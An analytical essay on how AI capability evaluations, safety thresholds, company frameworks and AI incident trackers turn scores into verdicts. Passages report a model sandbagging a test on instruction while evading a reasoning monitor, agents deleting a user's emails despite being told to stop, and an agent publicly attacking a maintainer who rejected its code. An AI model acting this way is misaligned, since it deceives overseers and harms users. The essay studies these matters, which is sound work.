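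On the other hand, all-or-nothing scoring can understate the danger, because a skilled attacker could take over at the step where the model gets stuck and then hand the work back. A model that reliably completes 31 of an attack's 32 steps but can't do the other would score 0, yet it would be very useful to that attacker. The most informative partial result may therefore be a list of the steps at which runs stopped. An attacker could work around a single sticking point, while failures scattered across the attack suggest that the model is generally unreliable.

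Scores also map unevenly to danger in other fields. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark scores are only ordinal. For a task such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative and further gains would matter less, so a small increase in score can reflect a large increase in ability, or the reverse. The same seems true of a single attack, where going from no completed runs to one in ten probably matters more than going from eight in ten to nine.

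### From pass and fail to a time horizon

Testers can also score each task as all-or-nothing and get a graded result from the pass rate across many tasks. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). With so many challenges, the 95% interval around 38% is only about 32% to 45%, if the challenges are independent.

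But a pass rate of 38% means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the challenges are. A time horizon expresses pass/fail results in a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person would need. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines model $j$'s time horizon at success rate $q$ as the value of $t$ at which $p_j(t) = q$, where $p_j(t)$ is the probability that the model solves a task that takes a person time $t$.

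METR's original method estimates this probability with logistic regression, which works with the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

$$\ln(\text{odds of success}) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

METR fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each model. A larger $\alpha$ means a more able model, and $\beta$ is how much the logarithm of the odds falls each time the task doubles in length. Solving for $t$ gives the time horizon:

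$$t_q = 2^{\left(\alpha - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)/\beta}$$

For example, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's first figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. At 50% the odds are even, so their logarithm is 0. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, and $\ln 4 = 1.386$. The longer time is 5.48 times the shorter, or 2.45 doublings, so

$$\beta = \frac{1.386}{2.45} \approx 0.565, \qquad \alpha = 0.565 \times \log_2 137 \approx 4.01$$

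with $t$ in minutes. These two numbers determine the whole curve:

| Time a person would need | GPT-5's estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

A time horizon therefore means little without its success rate. At 99%, the same formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 29 seconds, although there is no good reason to trust the curve that far from its middle. METR bases the horizon on the time a person would need for a task, not the time the model takes.

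If every model has the same slope $\beta$, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both grow at the same rate. In November 2025, AISI did find a doubling time of 8 months for both of its cyber horizons.

### How good is the human clock?

According to Nguyen and Fithian, several engineers typically attempted each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the human time. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had too few valid successes and used an expert's estimate instead.

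Leaving out failed human attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that accounting for these failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The growth rate is much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. That makes sense, because doubling every human time doubles every horizon but doesn't change how fast the horizons grow. An error that increased with task length would be more serious. For instance, if METR's harder tasks went to stronger engineers, the true doubling time could differ from the estimate. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

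A task's difficulty for an AI also doesn't rise at a steady rate with the time it takes humans, which is a deeper problem with using human time as the measure. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and replaced $\log_2 t$ in the formula with a flexible curve, $f(\log_2 t)$, shared by all models.

The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that tasks in that range that take people longer are barely harder for the models. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The method also predicted results left out of the fitting better than METR's straight line did.

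The flat stretch may help explain why METR's estimates for older models are so unstable, since a small change in measured success there changes the estimated time horizon a lot. When METR updated its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. GPT-5's estimate also changed a lot, rising from 138 minutes to 214, although it is well outside the flat stretch.

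These points weaken the case for treating equal multiples of a time horizon as equal gains in ability. They don't refute METR's finding of exponential growth, because the method fits the curve without using release dates and so doesn't build in the trend.

### Running out of difficult tasks

Fitting a logistic curve requires both failures and successes. If a model solves every task, a larger $\alpha$ always fits the results slightly better, so the estimate rises without limit and the time horizon has no finite value.

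AISI came close to this in May 2026. Its set of separate cyber tasks contained only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth as well when AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate time horizons.

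AISI therefore kept the limit, which is one-fortieth of the maximum it used for the simulated networks. Giving every model the same limit is a reasonable way to compare them over time. But with this limit, the test understates what the newest models can do, and AISI thinks they benefit most from a higher one. The resulting time horizon is for a deliberately restricted model, and a reader could easily mistake it for an estimate of what an attacker could achieve.

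Six tasks are also too few to locate an 80% horizon. A model that would solve 80% of all possible tasks of this length has a 26% chance of solving all six. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a horizon not much longer than the tasks, or with one many times longer. The human times were also uncertain, because AISI had only a few measurements for these tasks. By contrast, AISI's earlier estimate that horizons doubled every 4.7 months didn't depend heavily on any one model. Leaving out a single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

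METR had the same difficulty with software. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR's January update had more than doubled the number of tasks that take at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, but only five of these had measured human times, and the rest were estimates. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, which was still wide. Opus 4.6 came out soon afterwards. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours for that model, but advises against taking the exact figure literally. By April, the journalist Timothy B. Lee was warning in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

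In November, METR extended the range of its tests by using new, harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. If ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 applies to these tasks too, the 27-hour figure could be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62. Both would be far above the horizon of about one hour in March 2025.

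### Work that a program can't check

Measuring a time horizon requires a program that can distinguish success from failure, and many kinds of work have no such program. Kinniment and colleagues also tested models on some of this work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so a count of useful designs may be too strict to detect it. The count would be zero whether the models had no idea what to do or each design had just one serious flaw.

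Even a working checker may apply a lower standard than a person would. METR's *Notes* summarise a study of code changes that recent AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. All the changes passed the automated tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them.

A time horizon can depend heavily on the standard for passing. Suppose maintainers rejected half of a model's passing work at every task length. To get 50% of its work accepted, the model would have to pass the automated tests every time. Because the logistic curve never quite reaches 100%, the model would have no 50% horizon by the maintainers' standard, however long its horizon on the automated tests. METR's own tasks may have better checkers than SWE-bench, and METR points out that agents might do better with feedback from people.

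Human graders also have to set a pass standard, and a high one can hide large differences between models. Suppose a research group gives two models tasks from its own work and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. If neither model meets that standard on any task, both get a pass/fail score of zero, even if one averages 80% of the marks and the other 60%.

A manager deciding whether to hand over the work unchecked needs the zero, since an 80% average could easily make the better model look ready. If the manager will check and correct the work, the averages are what they need, because they suggest which model will leave less to fix. The group could also add a lower cut-off, such as the standard it would accept from a trainee. If the better model reached that level on one kind of task, the group could give it that work under supervision, an option that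 neither the zero nor the overall average would have revealed.

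## Turning test results into a capability threshold decision

A company that has tested a model must eventually decide whether to release it. It can decide separately for each feature and group of users, as OpenAI did when it planned to release GPT-6 Astra widely but limit its advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. Each of these decisions is still yes or no. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, most companies with safety policies prepare for these decisions by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards, and comparing test results with these thresholds.

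Test results rarely show for certain whether a model is over a threshold, so the company has to act on a probability, $p$, that it is. If the company adds safeguards to a model that isn't dangerous, it pays the cost of a false alarm, $C_{FA}$, such as delays and blocked legitimate work. If it leaves them off a dangerous model, it pays the cost of a miss, $C_M$. Both costs are measured against what the right decision would have cost. The expected cost of adding safeguards is $(1-p)\,C_{FA}$ and the expected cost of leaving them off is $p\,C_M$, so the company should add them when

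$$p\,C_M > (1-p)\,C_{FA}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA}+C_M}$$

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Add safeguards when $p$ is above |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 5 times | 17% |
| 20 times | 4.8% |
| 100 times | 1.0% |

If missing a dangerous capability is 20 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, the company should add safeguards whenever the probability that a model has the capability is above about 5%, which means adding them to many models that are probably harmless.

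People who weigh misses and false alarms differently from the company need the probability or the test results behind its verdict. Suppose testers think there is a 3% chance that a model can break into well-defended networks. A company that considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm would leave the extra safeguards off and report that the model is below the threshold. A hospital deciding whether to bring forward its security repairs might consider a miss 100 times as bad, so at 3% it should start the repairs. But the company would also report "below the threshold" if the chance were 0.1%, and then the hospital could wait, so the hospital can't decide from the report alone.

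A company can also require different amounts of evidence for different safeguards, because some are more disruptive than others. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", its threshold for the most dangerous cyber abilities. On that suspicion alone, it restricted Astra's network access, monitored all its work as an agent, and paused internal projects that didn't meet the new security rules. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. By then OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, and it warned users that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security. Restricting a test environment does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, so weak evidence can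 justify it, but interrupting customers needs stronger evidence.

### Tests that rule an ability in or out

How much a test result changes the probability depends on how often dangerous models pass the test and how often harmless ones do. Suppose testers start with a 20% probability that a model is dangerous and can choose between two tests:

| | Hard test | Basic test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 50% | 98% |
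| Harmless models that pass | 1% | 40% |
| Probability of danger after a pass | 93% | 38% |
| Probability of danger after a fail | 11% | 0.8% |

A pass on the hard test is enough to conclude that the model has the ability, because hardly any harmless model would pass. A fail isn't enough to rule the ability out, because it leaves an 11% chance that the model has it, which is above the 5% threshold. The basic test covers a skill that an attacker needs, so a model that fails it is almost certainly harmless, but passing it is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

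Ruling an ability out also requires testing the model at its best. If poor supporting software or refusals made dangerous models fail the basic test 20% of the time instead of 2%, a model that failed would have an 8% probability of being dangerous, which is again above the line.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes rule-out tests for the Critical threshold in biology, which covers helping an expert develop a new and highly dangerous biological threat. OpenAI ran four prediction tests, one of which asked how small changes to a well-studied human protein would affect its function. Prediction is more constrained than open-ended design, so OpenAI reasons that a low score may indicate limited ability at design. Astra scored 0.40 on the protein test, against a threshold of 0.60, and also fell short on the other three tests, so OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical for biology.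 OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts about three of the four score thresholds and calls them preliminary.

A test score far below chance is poor evidence that a model lacks biological skill, whatever the cause. In a test that OpenAI is retiring, the model had to find the one protein out of five that would bind to a target. Astra scored 0.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, while picking one protein at random would score 20%. OpenAI hadn't said that there was exactly one right answer, so Astra may have picked several proteins or none.

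Refusals can also determine whether a model reaches a test's cut-off. One of OpenAI's tests for "High", the capability threshold below Critical, has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge and a cut-off of 80%. Astra scored 63%, or 38 right answers, but it refused or avoided 16 questions. When OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 90%, or 54 questions. Astra would have reached the cut-off if it had answered at least ten of those 16 correctly.

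Counting refusals as correct gives an upper limit on ability, which is the right number for ruling an ability out but can't show that a model has it. On a different test, about fixing laboratory protocols, Astra's upper limit was 45%, so it was below the 54% threshold however one counts the refusals. Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of the four High tests, including the one with the 16 unanswered questions, and OpenAI treats it as High for biology as a precaution.

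A model might also fail a test deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught less than 11% of the sandbagged questions, versus nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. This doesn't show that Astra would sandbag without being told to. But OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging, so failing a test is weaker evidence of safety for Astra than for Sol.

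Rule-out tests stop being useful once every new model passes them. OpenAI has retired both tests it used for the High cyber threshold because models had reached the top of the scale. Testers then need a harder test that dangerous models would still almost always pass, and such tests become difficult to find as models improve.

### The company frameworks in late 2026

Anthropic published the first company framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. GovAI adds that these frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The three leading frameworks are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1,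 April 2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | High and Critical | Four separate thresholds | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels |
| Areas covered | Biology and chemistry; cyber; AI self-improvement | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
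| Who decides | Leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies |
| Main change in 2026 | First model rated Critical for cyber | Separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry | Added the lower, tracked levels |

A rating under one framework may have no equivalent under another. For example, OpenAI's framework has a Critical rating for cyber capabilities, but none of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cyberattacks, even though Anthropic's models are also strong at hacking.

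The companies differ in what they accept as evidence that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds for its biology tests but judges from all the evidence. Google DeepMind tests a new frontier model for specific threats before its first external release. If the model is below every capability threshold, Google DeepMind deems the risk acceptable. If the model is above one, the company judges whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough, and may take into account that other companies' models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis.

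In April, Google DeepMind added tracked levels meant to capture significant risks that appear at lower levels of ability. They apply to weapons and to AI research and misalignment, but not yet to cyber or manipulation. Where they exist, they replace a yes-or-no classification with three grades, so a model can trigger some action without reaching the critical level.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model if the model's abilities were sufficiently far from the thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. The February 2026 rewrite (Anthropic, 2026) recommends that any developer whose model reaches a threshold make a strong argument that the risk is contained, but it doesn't specify in advance which tests or safeguards the argument must include. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree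 about what makes a good risk assessment, and says it can't commit to following these recommendations if its competitors don't.

Even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. One way a model can cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research is if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. If training would normally become nine times as effective in a year, doubling the speed would make it 81 times as effective, because each half-year would bring a ninefold gain. Anthropic revised the threshold in April and July. The July version clarifies that AI tools could speed up research dramatically without crossing the threshold, as long as other factors slowed it down by just as much. Anthropic reasons that progress might then continue at the same rate instead of accelerating. That may be true, but a reader can't infer from "not crossed" that AI is contributing little to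 the research.

### How much early warning is enough

If a company tests its models only occasionally, it needs a warning before a model reaches the capability threshold. Google DeepMind (2024) planned from the start to test often enough to get that warning. Its current framework sets alert thresholds designed to flag when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

The necessary margin depends on how fast models improve. If ability doubles every $d$ months and the company tests every $T$ months, ability can grow by a factor of $2^{T/d}$ between tests. Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 100 hours, the company tests every six months, and time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR reported in November. The horizon could grow 3.2-fold between tests, so the alert should be at about 32 hours. If the measurement could also be too low by a factor of two, the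 alert should be at 16 hours. This lower alert would catch models whose horizons were underestimated, but a model measured accurately at 16 hours would trigger it nearly ten months before the trend reached the threshold.

A smooth trend can underestimate the safety margin needed, because capability can jump from one model to the next. In one of OpenAI's tests of breaking through software defences, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on one of 22 targets and Astra on ten. An alert threshold set for gradual improvement could easily have missed a jump of that size.

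Anthropic's original policy required a sixfold buffer between its models and a threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates of future progress, because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to justify a precise number. That is a fair criticism of the sixfold figure, but informal estimates are harder for outsiders to check. Google DeepMind can tighten its alert thresholds if progress speeds up, or loosen them if a model sets off an alert but appears to be far from the critical level. Loosening a threshold after a model has set off the alert may sometimes be right, but the company should publish its reason.

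At all three companies, insiders make the final decision. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the tracked levels but calls the governance section thin and says the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Anthropic has gone somewhat further towards outside scrutiny. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve any risk report that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks. Anthropic requires an external review only if the trust requests one, which it has been able to do since April, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

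### From scores to "Critical"

OpenAI rates a model Critical for cyber if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a broad goal. Neither condition contains a number, and "many" and "well-protected" leave room for judgement.

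OpenAI reports results from its own tests and from Irregular's, including these:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing programs without their source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking through software defences | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Irregular's hardest ("Elite") challenges | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

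Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. The scoring gives full credit if any of five attempts runs the attacker's code, so Astra could score 100% without succeeding every time. Astra may also have seen some of these flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different old flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it found and used two unreported flaws.

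The strongest evidence came from attacks on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, but weren't allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours it had built a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. They told Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

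Irregular's results are less clear-cut. Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but OpenAI reports that Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI and Irregular may have used different standards for "hardened". OpenAI's experts also gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular's tests had no public internet access.

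OpenAI didn't base the rating on a pass mark for any one test. Two working attacks on widely used software make the probability of danger far higher than 5%. Under the cost rule, it therefore hardly matters for safeguards whether Astra meets every word of the definition, which remains uncertain because one browser and one operating system may not count as "many" systems.

AISI's later *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) supports the second condition more directly. It reports that both models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose design had undergone a security review. AISI ran that test without the models' cyber safeguards, but the rating is supposed to measure what a model can do, rather than what the public can get it to do.

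OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the tests that informed the Critical cyber assessment separately from tests included only for information, which makes it easier to see which tests the rating is based on. The two Astra models differ in speed and cost, but the category they share doesn't show this.

### Reading a level from success rates

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a more explicit method. Testers sort tasks by difficulty, run each one several times, and plot the model's success rate at each difficulty. They choose a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and the model's capability level is the difficulty at which its curve falls to that rate. Irregular accepts that this loses information but argues that decision-makers often need a single number.

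The number depends on the chosen rate. Suppose two models have these success rates:

| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 95% | 60% | 5% | 0% |
| Model B | 90% | 60% | 30% | 15% | 5% |

If we draw straight lines between the points, Model A's success rate crosses 10% at a difficulty of 3.9 and Model B's at 4.5, so Model B has the higher level. At a success rate of 50%, Model A has the higher level, at 3.2 compared with 2.3 for Model B. The 10% rate makes more sense for an attacker who can keep trying, and the 50% rate makes more sense if the first failure would alert the victim.

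Low rates are also harder to measure. If Astra had a 10% chance of solving each of Irregular's seven Elite challenges and tried each once, it would have a 48% chance of failing them all. The zero in the table is therefore weak evidence that Astra's level is below Elite by a 10% standard.

Irregular then compares the levels with what particular attacks require. An attack may need several skills at once, and more than one combination may work. For an autonomous attack on a large company, skill at sending deceptive messages is not enough, but it becomes much more dangerous alongside even basic skill at exploiting flaws and moving through a network. Averaging the skill levels would hide these requirements. If an attack needs level 3 in two skills, a model with levels 3 and 3 can carry it out and a model with levels 5 and 1 can't, although their averages are equal.

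### Publishing the verdict, the evidence or both

A security team or regulator that reads a bare verdict such as "Critical" knows that OpenAI considers the model dangerous without having to interpret a dozen benchmarks. Lawmakers can also attach duties to a category more easily than to a graded score. A bare verdict reveals less to attackers, too. OpenAI, for example, withheld the names of the products that Astra broke into because the flaws might not have been fixed yet.

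A yes-or-no line can also commit a company in advance. A company that has promised safeguards above a certain level can't easily decide later that an unwelcome score is acceptable. But this works only if the company says beforehand which results would cross the line, and keeps its promise. Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite weakened that kind of commitment. GovAI thinks that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow, though it says the effect will depend on how Anthropic and its competitors act. Honesty makes the policy more credible, but the policy now gives outsiders less to hold Anthropic to.

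The case against reporting only whether a model crossed a threshold is that this hides how close the result was and makes the threshold look more precise than it is. Astra solved 78.05% of the problems in OpenAI's test of fixing bugs in AI research, which corresponds to 32 of 41. OpenAI reports that this was below its indicative threshold for High in AI self-improvement. With so few problems, the 95% interval is 63% to 88%. If the threshold were 85%, three more solved bugs would have put Astra over it, and chance alone could easily produce that difference.

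McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard that would expose such margins. They developed it with advice from 23 experts, initially for chemical and biological tests. Among other things, they ask evaluators to disclose:

- which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out
- the number of questions, the scoring method and how well human graders agreed, or whether anyone checked an automated grader against people or other automated graders
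- average or best scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs
- how human experts performed, or another comparison if that isn't feasible
- what evidence would overturn the conclusion, and whether the company wrote this down before testing
- any notable disagreement about what the results mean

OpenAI's biology results for Astra already include much of this, such as the number of questions, the thresholds and, for several tests, expert scores. Its cyber results include many scores but don't make clear what result would have led OpenAI to conclude that Astra was *not* Critical. STREAM covers only how well tests are reported, so a company could follow it perfectly and still run a bad test.

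McCaslin and colleagues also suggest that a company leave sensitive details out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as AISI, and publish a statement from that body. The company could still publish the score, its uncertainty and the cut-off alongside the verdict. For a test such as the one with 41 bugs, that would take one line and be of almost no use to an attacker.

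## Deciding whether an event counts as an AI incident

A company can easily publish a capability test's score beside the verdict, because it has the score. An incident tracker often keeps no record of the events it leaves out, so it can't publish comparable information about them. Its rule for deciding whether an event counts as an incident therefore affects every figure it publishes.

### Two trackers with different rules

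The AI Incident Database counts an event as an incident if an AI system was implicated and someone alleges that the event harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment. Its human editors don't rule on every factual claim, so an allegation in the database may be unproven.

OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It classifies an event that could plausibly lead to such harm as a hazard.

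| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless car injures someone | Incident | Incident |
| A driverless car almost hits someone | Incident | Hazard |
| A government funds AI weapons that nobody has used yet | At most an "issue" | Hazard |
| One system fails in the same way many times | May be "variants" of one incident | May be grouped into one entry |

The two trackers' incident totals therefore measure different things, because only one includes near misses.

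The database's founders chose "incident" over "accident" to include deliberate harm, and over "hazard" because they wanted a word that referred to an event, according to the slides for AI Incident Database's *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that, after two years, requiring an event had left the editors with a backlog of reports that described only a risk. They created the "issue" category for these reports, which added a third outcome to what had been a yes-or-no rule.

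The OECD monitor uses LLMs to apply its rule to news stories. A small model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The LLMs then classify each article about an event, and the event gets the most common label. In March 2026, the monitor's entry *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (OECD, 2026) listed 15 articles about one study of misbehaving chatbots. The LLM labeled 14 of them "incident" and one "hazard", because it found no report of direct harm in that one. The event's final label is "incident", which doesn't show that one article was classified differently.

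That entry also shows how much a tracker's count depends on what it treats as one event. The study found nearly 700 cases, but the monitor recorded them as a single incident.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. But some of the 2025 entries covered many people at once, and they estimated that the 12 entries together included between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. The rise is at least 5,000-fold if harms are counted instead of entries. Three of the 12 entries were also reports of safety tests, which another tracker might have left out.

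### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience study

The study behind those 15 articles came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for real cases of scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers don't share. They collected posts on X, formerly Twitter, from October 2025 to March 2026, and narrowed them down in stages:

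| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search terms and had an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a quick screen by a cheap LLM | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at 5 or more out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

The first LLM had instructions to let doubtful posts through. But Opus 4.6 had instructions to choose the lower score when unsure between two, and to assume an ordinary mistake when unsure whether an AI system was scheming or had made one.

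Deciding whether posts described the same event also required judgement. One case, in which an AI agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while she told it to stop, produced 112 posts. Software grouped similar posts, and the researchers then checked every group of three or more. They split one group of five posts about the coding tool Replit into five incidents, even though their notes describe one post as a round-up and two as later reports of events already in the group. The three extra incidents make little difference to the total of 698.

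The cut-off at 5 matters far more. Scores from 0 to 4 are for posts that are irrelevant, lack evidence or have a plausible innocent explanation. The higher scores work as follows:

| Score | What it requires | Incidents with this score | Incidents left if the cut-off is here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence that scheming or something like it is the likelier explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful | 516 | 698 |
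| 6 | Strong evidence, but behaviour limited in scope or severity | 152 | 182 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of significant misconduct or concealment | 29 | 30 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic or both misaligned and covert | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 | 0 |

Raising the cut-off by one point removes 74% of the incidents, and raising it by two removes 96%. The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

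Shaffer Shane and colleagues don't report how many posts scored 4, so readers can't apply a lower cut-off to the published figures. That number could be large, because roughly three times as many posts scored 5 as scored 6, and Opus 4.6 had to give doubtful cases the lower score.

The scale also combines the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour. A score of 5 can go to a perfectly documented but minor case, such as an agent changing one setting without permission, or to a long deception partially evidenced by a blurry screenshot. A safety researcher would want to investigate the deception and could probably ignore the changed setting. Opus 4.6 also scored each post separately for harm, so the researchers could have reported evidence and harm side by side.

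A post could qualify by showing either covert behaviour or a departure from the user's wishes, without needing to show both. Shaffer Shane and colleagues therefore call the 698 cases "scheming-related" rather than "scheming". They accept that many of the worst cases, such as deleted databases, may have happened because a model misunderstood its instructions.

### How far the cut-off can be trusted

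To check the scoring, two experts independently scored 52 posts from 0 to 9. The weighted kappa was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Opus 4.6 and their consensus, though a consensus is easier to agree with than one person.

Neither figure measures agreement about what counts as an incident. A post must score at least 5 to count, but weighted kappa barely penalises a disagreement between a 4 and a 5. Such disagreements are probably common, because 74% of the incidents scored exactly 5. The researchers could have used the same 52 pairs of scores to calculate an ordinary kappa for whether each post counts as an incident, but they don't report one.

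The researchers also chose the 52 posts to include both clear examples of scheming-related behaviour and posts without any. In the real data, only about one screened post in 205 scored 5 or more. If Opus 4.6 wrongly gave 5 or more to one in 400 of the screened posts, about 460 of the 895 would be false alarms. A check on 52 posts is far too small to detect that error rate. The researchers could estimate it much better by having experts read a random sample of the 895, along with some posts that scored 4.

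In the study's best-known result, Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, 4.9 times as many. Several statistical tests show that this rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. It remained significant after they adjusted for growth in the number of screened posts and in negative posts about AI.

But they ran all of these tests on incidents that scored 5 or more, and never checked whether the trend held with a cutoff of 6 or 7. Their published totals are compatible with no rise in the better-supported or more serious cases. Suppose the 182 incidents that scored 6 or more were spread evenly over the five months, so that each 32-day period had about 38. The first period would then have had 27 incidents that scored exactly 5, and the last 281. These numbers fit every total in the paper.

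That probably did not happen, and it would be easy to check. If incidents that scored 7 or more followed the overall trend, there would have been about three in the first period and 14 in the last. A split that uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so even 30 incidents are enough for a rough test. Omitting this check is strange, because the instructions to Opus 4.6 say that scores of 7 to 9 should be the reliable guide to trends.

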